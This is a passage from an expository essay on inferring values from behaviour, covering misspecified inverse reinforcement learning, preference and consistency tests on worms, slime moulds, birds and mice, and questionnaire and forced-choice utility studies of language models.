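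The creature that discounts hyperbolically doesn't meet the condition. An observer who assumes a discount factor γ of 0.9 calculates that it is best to wait for 15 tomorrow, but the creature never waits.

Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor (γ), or to a wrong account of where actions lead, even if everything else is right. Suppose a reward function gives 90 for entering a certain room and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. With a γ of 0.9, the later 100 is discounted to 90 and the two amounts cancel, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the agent's reward function includes them. But an agent with a γ of 0.5 would gain 90 − 50 = 40 from each visit. The observer could therefore infer a reward function under which this agent ought to go out of its way to visit the room. Skalse and Abate later wrote that such results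 should apply to most behavioural models.

This standard is strict because it requires exactly the same optimal policies. Skalse and Abate presume that a nearly correct discount factor would produce similar policies. They note that the problem can disappear if the observer knows enough about the reward in advance. For example, if only one event in the agent's world carries reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best.

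### How large the errors can get

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions. To compute it, Skalse and Abate remove the parts of each reward function that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to a standard length, and halve the distance between the results. Without the scaling, a reward function would look far from a copy of itself multiplied by 100, though the agent wants the same things under both, and two very small reward functions would look close even if they were opposites. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they are opposites.

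They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, suppose a creature would pick sugar over salt 50.1 per cent of the time, but a slight habit of reaching to the left, where the salt is, lowers this to 49.9 per cent. An observer who overlooks the habit infers that the creature prefers salt, even though the habit changes its behaviour by only 0.2 percentage points. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is then 1, the largest possible.

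A creature that cared a great deal about sugar but chose very clumsily would behave the same way as one that was nearly indifferent to it, so we can't conclude from the behavior alone that this mistake does little harm.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a more general result for agents with a continuous range of actions, which they illustrate with an agent that picks a number between 0 and 1. If its unknown reward parameter θ is near 0, low numbers are worth more to it, and if θ is near 1, high numbers are. It picks 1, so the observer infers that θ is near 1. This inference is wrong if the agent's θ is actually near 0 and agents with θ near 0 wildly overrate a tiny range of numbers around 1. As that range narrows, the agent's behaviour gets arbitrarily close to the observer's model, but the observer still infers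 that θ is near 1.

Hong and colleagues show that such an agent exists for any assumed model and any set of observed actions. They consider it unlikely in practice, because its quirk would have to affect exactly the actions the observer happened to see. This seems right for natural minds, since a crow's quirks did not evolve to fit a future experiment.

### When a better model gives better values

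Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. Under two conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where the divergence measures how badly the assumed model predicts the agent's actions when given the agent's true reward. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error.

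The first condition is that the data single out one value of θ. The second, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for an option never makes an agent switch away from it. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla doesn't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues give a simple case that violates the second condition, a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate object that the first condition fails in most real cases and that nobody has shown whether the second normally holds.

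The bound can also be too loose to help. For an agent with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the right-hand side is 500. If θ lies between 1 and 4, its squared error can't exceed 9, so a limit of 500 times 2/c adds no information unless c is very large.

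Their experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Simulated agents moved around small grids with a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a distant goal worth 3. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the assumed model and the agent's actual behavior. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers mixed more of the network's policy into a model of a near-perfect player, the inferred reward became more accurate.

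In each of these tests, however, the observer inferred only one number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. A mind with many wants leaves more room for error. The researchers also improved their model by mixing in the correct answer, which nobody knows for a crow.

A wrong model of an agent's irrationality can distort the inferred values more than the irrationality itself does. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares simulated agents with different biases. When the observer knew each agent's bias, the inferred reward varied much less from one bias to another than it did when the observer treated every agent as Boltzmann-rational. In one example, a short-sighted agent takes a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

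A more realistic model of planning doesn't always change the inferred values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) modelled people as looking only a limited number of steps ahead, with the number depending on the situation. The study covered 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The new model predicted 64.7 per cent of actions in the first task and 71.8 per cent in the second, against 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for the standard method, but the rewards inferred by the two methods were consistent. The usual assumption about foresight may therefore have caused little error here, although nobody knows these people's true rewards and both methods could be wrong in the same way.

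### Agents that are still learning

Most of these results assume that the agent has settled into a fixed policy. A crow trying a new food and a person still finding out which films they enjoy have not. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about such an agent's preferences while it learns, if the observer sees its actions but not the rewards it receives.

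The first assumption is only that the agent is a *no-regret* learner, which means that the amount it loses per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by a simple method. For a single repeated choice, the observer predicts that the agent likes its most recent action best. The observer's total loss from acting on these predictions is at most one unit more than the agent's own loss while learning.

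However, no method is guaranteed to recover how much the agent values each option. An agent that always takes sugar over salt is a no-regret learner whether it values salt almost as much as sugar or not at all. Its behaviour is the same in both cases, so an assistant couldn't tell how large a payment would persuade the agent to give up the sugar.

An observer can learn more under the stronger assumption that the agent makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β and the sum of all the rewards can then recover the size of each reward by counting how often the agent takes each action. They conjecture that the observer could also match the agent's eventual choice probabilities at a certain rate.

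An observer therefore can't infer more than an unfamiliar mind's favourite option without knowing how that mind learns. The weaker assumption covers many kinds of learner, but it still excludes any creature that never learns to get what it wants.

### Knowing the goal is not enough

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an agent that has an internal model of the world and always makes the decision it expects to be best. They assume that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where the observer watches it. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, including how well each result meets the agent's goal.

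Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B.

 

There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them have good blood pressure. Among those two, treatment A works for one type and treatment B works for both. Now suppose every patient also takes a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The data don't show how the other three types would respond to either treatment in that condition, so the AI could believe either of the following:

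| What the AI believes about the other three types | Patients it expects A to help | Patients it expects B to help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps none of them, B helps two | 20 per cent | 80 per cent |
| A helps all of them, B helps none | 80 per cent | 40 per cent |

Both beliefs fit everything the observer has seen, but they lead to opposite decisions. An observer who held the first belief and saw the AI choose A might conclude that it had stopped caring about its patients.

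Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In an example like this one, the observer counts every unseen case as a success for that decision and as a failure for some alternative. If the alternative still comes out ahead, the agent won't take the decision. Here B is guaranteed to succeed in only 40 per cent of cases, while A could succeed in 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out A. Ruling out a decision is easier if the new condition was common in the original data.

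These limits hold for any internal architecture, as long as a causal model of the world can represent how the agent decides, so they would apply to an alien doctor as much as to a medical AI. But they assume a competent agent with a known goal. An observer who also has to infer the goal is in a worse position.

### Asking for less than a full model

An observer could assume only a limit on how bad the agent's mistakes are, without modelling them in detail. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assign each demonstrator a number ε, a limit on how far its behaviour could fall short of the best possible. They keep every reward function under which each demonstrator stays within its limit.

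The creature picks sugar 88 per cent of the time, and its rewards for sugar and salt add up to 1. If it prefers salt by a gap of g, its choices lose it 0.88g on average. Capping that loss at an ε of 0.2 rules out any preference for salt larger than about 0.23. An ε of 0.9 rules out nothing, so the creature could be a contrary chooser.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can shrink to rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator behaves nearly optimally. They also construct cases where standard methods keep a fixed error while the error of their own method can be made arbitrarily small.

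This approach needs no theory of why the agent makes mistakes, so it is attractive for unfamiliar minds. But its guarantees require each ε, the limit on how far the agent is assumed to fall short of its best, to be large enough to allow the true reward. Someone would already need to know a good deal about what a crow wants to judge how far it falls short.

A slightly wrong model may also be tolerable when the observer can watch the agent in several environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) look for rewards that still predict good behaviour after the effects of actions change. Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify such a reward. Villin and colleagues choose the environments that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty, and in their experiments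 this required up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

The main results assume that the agent is optimal apart from random noise of a known strength, and that its reward is a weighted sum of features the observer has already listed. If this model is wrong, for example because the observer has misjudged the noise level, the results still hold, but with an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal. A mind that is nearly optimal by its own standards would therefore add little error, provided the listed features include what it cares about.

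### What counts as a nearby mind

These results cover minds that are close to the assumed model, though they differ in what counts as close. Hong and colleagues' reassuring bound covers agents whose choices the model predicts well when it is given their true reward. The 2026 results on imperfect demonstrators and transferable rewards cover agents that do nearly as well as they can. The Boltzmann result covers a much wider group, since an agent may make very strange mistakes as long as it takes its best action more often than any other.

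None of these measures can show how far an arbitrary mind is from a human one. Each compares an agent's behaviour with what its true values would recommend or with what a model predicts from those values, and we don't know the values of an unfamiliar mind. An experimenter could partly measure the distance for the salt-deprived rats by checking how well a model of human choice predicts their behaviour, but this would cover only one want in one species.

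Even very similar behaviour would not guarantee similar values. An agent with a sensitivity of 0.01 and one with a sensitivity of −0.01 behave almost identically because both choose almost at random, but the second is a contrary chooser, slightly favouring the options it values less. To use a human model on either agent, an observer would need to know whether its sensitivity was positive or negative, and no theorem about small errors provides that information.

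## What happens when preference tests are applied to animals

Biologists and economists have applied models of human choice to worms, slime moulds, birds and mice. Some of these models transfer easily. For example, a worm with 302 neurons can pass a test that economists use on shoppers. It is much less clear that we can learn anything from this about what the worm values.

### Choices that fit together

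The theory of *revealed preference* is a way to infer a person's preferences from their choices. Suppose a crow takes walnuts over bread and bread over peanuts. If its preferences are *transitive*, it will also take walnuts over peanuts. If it takes the peanuts instead, its choices form a circle, and nobody can assign values to the three foods so that the crow always takes the more valuable one.

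Choices between single items leave out amounts and prices. Economists include them by watching what somebody buys on a fixed budget as prices change. Here a shopper spends $8 on each of two days:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | What she buys | What the other day's basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges | $7 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 |

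On both Monday and Tuesday, she could have bought the other day's basket and had a dollar left for more fruit, so each choice suggests that she prefers the basket she bought. If more fruit is always better, no utility function is consistent with both choices.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids such contradictions. If her choices show, directly or through a chain of other baskets, that basket X is at least as good to her as basket Y, she must never buy Y when X would cost less than her budget. Some utility function could explain a set of choices if and only if the choices obey the axiom.

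### Worms on a budget

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested food preferences in worms in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*. They clamped each worm by the middle at the border between two streams of liquid carrying different bacteria. Worms grow well on the bacteria in one stream and slightly less well on those in the other. The worm could swing its head into either stream, and electrodes recorded how often its throat pumped in each.

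The researchers treated each of the worm's feeding pumps as a dollar. Diluting a food raised its price, because each pump then brought in fewer bacteria. They still assumed that more is better, but they didn't need the worm to know it had a budget, because a pump used in one stream couldn't be used in the other.

The experiment used 203 worms, about half of which had spent a day on a plate with both foods. Each worm fed for 12 minutes at one of seven combinations of prices. Each group's average choices were consistent with the axiom, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them closely.

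Passing this test is limited evidence that the worms' preferences are consistent, because worms choosing at random would have passed 87 per cent of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore used the curve they had fitted to predict the worms' choices on a harder set of 11 budgets, which random choosers pass only 6 per cent of the time. They estimated that the worms would pass with a probability of at least 98 per cent, but they did not test any worms on those budgets. Each worm also faced only one combination of prices, so it had no opportunity to contradict itself, and the results show consistency only in the average choices of many worms.

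Katzen and colleagues also prove that a worm will always satisfy the axiom if it spends a larger share of its pumps on a food the denser that food is relative to the other. To break the axiom, a worm would have to eat less of the good food on the budget where that food is relatively denser. A worm following the rule always eats more of it there, because it spends a larger share of its pumps on the good food and each pump brings in more. It could follow this simple rule just by bending its head further towards the better side.

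As a partly independent check, the researchers recorded from a smell neuron called AWC. It responded to a switch from the good food to the other one, but its activity didn't track the fitted utility across the seven test conditions. Other neurons might represent the utility, or none might.

### The same species choosing in circles

*C. elegans* worms fail a simpler test. Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with a different smell or taste on either side. They compared 28 options, including a plain buffer, in all 378 possible pairs. More than 85 per cent of the time, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more when offered alone.

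Iwanir and colleagues found three odours that, at certain strengths, worms ranked in a circle. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can choose in a circle even when none of its members would, as voters sometimes do. To test for this, the researchers took the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl and made them choose again. The second time, those worms also preferred diacetyl, so the circle didn't come from differences in taste between worms.

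Complete circles made up only 3 per cent of the 243 triplets of different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence. This circle seems to arise because the odours interfere with each other unequally. A moderate background of diacetyl turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while a background of trimethylthiazole did not change their attraction to diacetyl. Recordings suggest that the interference begins in the sensory neurons.

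The worm may have no fixed ranking of the three odours, or it may have one but be unable to smell properly when diacetyl is present. The recordings show where the interference happens, but someone still has to decide whether to treat it as a sensory fault or as part of what the worm wants.

### A decoy for a slime mould

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested an organism with no neurons. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls towards food, and bright light damages it. The moulds were offered 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal under a bright light, and they went to each equally often (described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*). Latty and Beekman then added a third food, 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark. The moulds mostly ignored it, but now about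 80 per cent of them chose the 3 per cent oatmeal and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent oatmeal.

This breaks the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the rule that adding an option shouldn't change the choice between the others. It also breaks *regularity*, the rule that adding an option shouldn't make an existing one more popular. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that a poor third option also shifted the choices of starved moulds.

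*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) explains that humans, bees and birds all change their preferences when a decoy appears. Beekman and Latty deliberately chose a brainless organism to test whether this is a side effect of having neurons. The mould's preferences changed too, and the paper concludes that organisms compare the available options rather than giving each one an absolute value.

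Bateson (2002) offered starlings three food sources that differed in how much the number of pellets varied, and found no overall violation of transitivity or regularity. Adding a third option did strengthen the birds' preference for their favourite over their second choice, so context had some effect on their choices. Individual ants are swayed by decoys, according to Beekman and Latty, but *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants looking for a new home are sometimes immune. A preference test could therefore give different results for a colony and for its members.

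The mould's trade-off between food and safety also varies. Beekman and Latty report that food has to be five times as concentrated before the mould will forage in the light. That is hard to reconcile with an even split between food at 5 per cent concentration in the light and 3 per cent in the dark. An observer who took either ratio as the mould's fixed trade-off would mispredict the result of the other experiment.

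### When inconsistency is the best policy

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal can get food as fast as possible and still violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This can happen when the current options provide information about which options will soon appear or disappear.

In an invented example, a crow can eat a seed worth 2 in one minute or crack a nut worth 10 in ten minutes. If no other food is coming, it should take the nut. Now suppose there is also a stale crust, which the crow would never eat. The crust is a sign that people are having a picnic and will drop a piece of cake worth 4 every two minutes. The crow should now eat the seed and spend the next nine minutes collecting four pieces of cake, for a total of 18. An experimenter who recorded only the options "seed, nut,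 crust" would see the crow's preference reverse when a worthless option was added.

BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that an animal can do best by choosing B over A, C over B, and A over C, given certain food values and chances that the options will appear or vanish. A failed consistency test may therefore mean only that the experimenter described the options too narrowly. An animal whose ancestors foraged in changing surroundings may behave as if new food might appear, even in a laboratory dish where none will.

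### Inferring goals from movement

Consistency tests show whether some utility function would fit an animal's choices, while inverse reinforcement learning estimates that function. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues used the method on worms crawling across a plate that was warmer at one end. They raised the worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then tracked groups of 80 to 150 for an hour on plates with one of three temperature ranges.

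They changed the standard method in two ways to suit a worm. First, they described its situation by the temperature it feels and how fast that temperature is changing, because a worm doesn't know where it is on the plate. Second, they allowed for the fact that a moving body tends to keep going. Their model is

P(next state) ∝ P(drifting there without steering) × exp(value of that state),

where the value is the future reward the worm can expect, minus the cost of steering. The exponential is the one in Boltzmann rationality, so the method keeps the assumption that the worm tends towards what it values.

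Fed worms valued 20°C most and used the rate of temperature change to steer towards it. Starved worms valued 20°C less than the surrounding temperatures and did not use the rate of change to move away from it.

Three checks supported the result. A model that used both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out data better than one that used temperature alone. Neither of the fed worms' two main patterns of movement appeared in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. When the researchers destroyed a pair of neurons known to detect changes in temperature, the part of the inferred value that depended on those changes disappeared.

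These checks are better evidence for the account of how worms navigate than for the claim that the method identifies which states are "pleasant and unpleasant" for them. A fed worm has learned that 20°C goes with food, and a starved one has learned that it doesn't. Both might want nothing but food and differ only in where they expect to find it. The method doesn't represent expectations separately, so it records this as a difference in what the worms value.

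Methods for mice often don't assume that the animal has a single fixed goal. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) analyses 20 mice that roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours, half of them water-restricted. In the water-restricted group, the method found one pattern in which mice went straight to the water port and another in which they returned to the entrance and stayed there. The researchers called these "thirsty" and "tired". In the other group, they found "exploring" and "tired".

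The experimenters had caused the thirst, much as others made rats want salt by depriving them of it, so they had independent evidence for that label. They had none for the label "tired", and a mouse that returns to the entrance and stays may be tired or may feel safer there.

Another method, Dynamic-IRL, infers a mixture of reward functions whose proportions shift over time. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) objects that the method relies on selected recordings of equal length, and that selecting them could distort the natural pattern of behaviour. Dynamic-IRL also needs a finite table of situations, so it can't handle an animal's continuous movement directly.

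A stricter check is to compare the inferred rewards with a measurement the method doesn't use. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the behaviour of freely exploring mice into ten units, such as grooming and sniffing, and infers rewards from 159 sequences of them. The average inferred reward correlated at about 0.3 with the mice's average dopamine signal, so one accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. The comparison is also a valid check only if dopamine is a good measure of what a mouse values.

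### What an animal will pay

Animal welfare researchers want to know how much an animal wants something, as well as which of two things it prefers. In a consumer-demand test, the animal has to press a lever or push past a weighted barrier to reach a good or escape something unpleasant, and the experimenter increases the work required. *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, a paper on a home-cage test for mice, explains how to interpret the results. A good is a necessity if the animal keeps obtaining almost as much of it when the work increases, and a luxury or of little importance if consumption falls steeply. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* adds that welfare research gives particular weight to necessities, for which an animal will do almost any amount of work.

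Economists measure this response by *elasticity*, the percentage change in consumption for each 1 per cent change in price. Katzen and colleagues cite studies in which rats' demand for food pellets and water was inelastic, as expected of necessities. But they measured elasticities of about −2.2 and −1.9 for their worms' two foods. Doubling the price of the better food therefore cut consumption by nearly four fifths, which, taken at face value, would make food a luxury for worms.

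Katzen and colleagues offer the better explanation that demand is usually elastic when substitutes are available, and that worms grow well on about 80 per cent of the hundreds of bacterial species in their habitat. Part of the figure also follows from the definition of price. A worm whose throat pumped at a constant rate would take in half as much food when the food's density halved, so it would have an elasticity of −1 without responding to the price.

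These problems matter less when an experimenter offers one animal two goods in the same apparatus and knows the animal's other options. Comparing species is much harder, because pressing a lever may take a mouse far more effort than it takes a rat. So if a rat presses more times for food than a mouse does, that doesn't show that the rat wants food more.

### Fitting a utility function and finding values

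Some researchers would say that nothing more is needed. Katzen and colleagues point out that revealed preference theory requires neither conscious choice nor any particular representation in the brain. They argue that an organism that maximises utility also maximises subjective value, because it is reasonable to maximise only what one values. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on slime moulds, likewise defines a decision by an organism's observable actions, without assuming anything about what produces them. A follower of Dennett could accept much of this if the wants attributed to an animal predicted its behaviour in detail.

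A simple mechanism might be how a simple creature values things, since human choices have mechanisms too. According to the same review, most of the mould's choices between two options need only a direct movement towards or away from a stimulus. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* finds that worms devalue food that is hard to eat, as economic models predict, and traces this to differences in how readily they leave a patch of food.

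An animal can pass a consistency test without having the values that the fitted function describes. For example, a creature that hates red fruit but always takes it would pass, because its choices never conflict. Failing the test doesn't show that an animal has no values, since people often fail such tests and nobody concludes that they value nothing.

Katzen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't determine what their worms are maximising. The worms ate some of both foods at every price, which rules out maximising the amount of food, the amount of good food or, on a simple model, growth. They may like variety, or they may keep sampling the other food stream in case something better turns up. They may also be unable to reverse a swing of the head in time, and so might not want the mixture at all. The same utility function fits all three explanations, but someone looking after the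 worms would serve a mixture if they like variety, and perhaps only the better food if they can't reverse the swing in time.

A defender of the simpler view can answer that more choices would settle the matter. For example, an experimenter could build a chip in which a worm can stay in one stream without swinging its head, and see whether it still eats both foods. That would be a good experiment, but interpreting the result requires assuming that a worm's behavior is a better guide to what it wants when it faces fewer obstacles. This assumption is reasonable, but it isn't among the axioms of revealed preference.

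## What happens when human value tests are applied to language models

A language model can answer any question that a person can, so researchers can give it tests designed for people, even though a very different system produces the answers. Questionnaires mostly fail. Forced-choice tests work better, because a utility function fitted to some of a model's choices predicts its other choices well. But the same function is poor at predicting what the model does in other settings.

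### When a test measures the same thing twice

Psychologists say that a test has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing in two populations. They often model an answer to a questionnaire item as

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise.

The trait is whatever the test is meant to measure, such as anxiety. The loading is how strongly the trait affects the answer, and the intercept is the average answer when the trait is zero. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that strong invariance requires both the loadings and the intercepts to match across the two populations, while metric invariance requires only the loadings to match.

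If models have an intercept one point higher than people do, a model and a person who are equally anxious will get different scores, though we can still compare one model with another. If the loading is zero for models, the item doesn't measure their anxiety, even if they answer it reliably. The loading and intercept are assumptions about how a mind turns a trait into an answer, much as a planner is an assumption about how it turns values into behaviour.

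### Agreeing with opposite statements

Many questionnaires include statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while somebody who agrees with everything will agree with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, one can separate the two tendencies like this:

- trait = 3 + (average on forward items − average on reversed items) / 2
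- response bias = (average on forward items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

A person who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. For each of five traits, some statements describe the trait and others describe its opposite. People's average answers to the two kinds of statement correlated negatively, between −0.69 and −0.82, as they should if people respond to what the statements mean. The models' averages correlated positively, between +0.61 and +0.81. Response bias explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation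 between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

These figures describe differences between models, so they might only mean that all the models have similar personalities. But the models' trait scores clustered near the midpoint for every trait, as one would expect from systems that respond weakly to the content. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than small ones. The ten proprietary models did better, though their bias on two of the traits was still about twice the human median.

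People's answers to personality questionnaires fall into five groups, known as the Big Five. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' answers did not fall into these groups, even when standard reliability scores looked good. It also describes models whose answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the models answered more questions. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people's scores barely changed when the researchers reworded the questions, with agreement between 0.88 and 0.94. The four models tested were generally less consistent.

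Opinion surveys have similar problems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reversed the answer options in 180 survey questions, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Either change often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the people of 15 countries.

A questionnaire can also pick up a real difference between models other than the one it was designed to measure. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyses the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires and finds one dominant dimension. This dimension is associated with items about having an inner life and with how socially desirable the answers are. So a model's score for loneliness might mostly reflect how readily it talks as if it had feelings.

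### Fitting a utility function to a model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used forced choices instead of rating scales. The researchers asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and required them to answer "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options.

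They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities one unit apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time. Like Boltzmann rationality, this formula would get a contrary chooser backwards.

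Larger models had more coherent preferences across 500 outcomes. In fewer than 1 per cent of the triplets sampled, the largest models preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected-utility theory requires. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

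The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives saved, and then looked for quantities with equal utility. By this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The exchange rate is easy to misread because a slight leaning towards one country can make it extreme if the model hardly responds to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the rate is e raised to the power of the gap in b, divided by a. A gap of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 if a is 1, but 10 if a is 0.1.

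### A neutral option

Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the same countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The model chose the midpoint for every pair, so all 11 countries came out equal. When they removed the midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that models construct such answers in response to the question's format and that the ranking is not a stable preference.

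Mazeika and colleagues could reply that forced choices are meant to reveal values that direct questions miss. They note that GPT-4o may deny valuing some nationalities more when asked directly. We would reasonably suspect bias in a person who called all lives equal but always rescued the Japanese patient. But a forced choice can also turn a negligible leaning into a complete ranking. The experiment seems to show how GPT-4o breaks ties, which matters if someone lets it make such decisions, but it doesn't show that the model would give up anything for the lives it ranks higher.

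The two teams' results on the order of options can also both be right, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the kind of instability that Khan and colleagues measured. Mazeika and colleagues found that models sometimes pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question has no option for it, because averaging made the utility function fit much better. After averaging, the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed stable across seven languages, different option labels and long passages of irrelevant software code.

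### Coherent preferences that motivate nothing

We expect people to work harder for outcomes they strongly prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices about religions, animal species, countries and policies. These utilities predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy on average.

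Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version the model ranked that outcome high, and in the other it ranked it low. A panel of other models judged which entry was better without knowing which was which:

| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
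|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2 per cent |
| An appeal to make a strong effort, against no appeal | 76.8 per cent |
| "You are world-class", against "You are skilled" | 61.2 per cent |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5 per cent |

The first row is indistinguishable from chance. The second row shows that the models could write better when told to and that the judges could notice the improvement. So the method found a coherent ranking, but this test did not detect any motivating effect from it.

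The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and a sceptical person might not write a better essay either. The last row makes this explanation less likely, because harmful causes did lower the quality of the work. However, the researchers chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the models may have been reacting to the wording without expecting anything to happen.

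Fitted preferences also transfer poorly to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to a model's answers and uses them to predict its moves in the final round of several games, when it has no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own payoff, while errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

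Asking models about their own priorities doesn't solve the problem. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the weight models report giving to a missed medical condition, relative to a false alarm, with the weight their decisions imply. The reported weights were often exaggerated, but the implied weights changed substantially when the prompt stated the probability that the patient had the condition. As with the creature that thought someone had swapped its jars, an observer who misjudges a model's beliefs will also misjudge its priorities.

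### Making models do what they choose

Economists trust choices more when they have consequences for the chooser. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. They argue that an earlier study, *Alignment Revisited* (2025), didn't measure revealed preferences even though it claimed to, because it used hypothetical choices about runaway trolleys.

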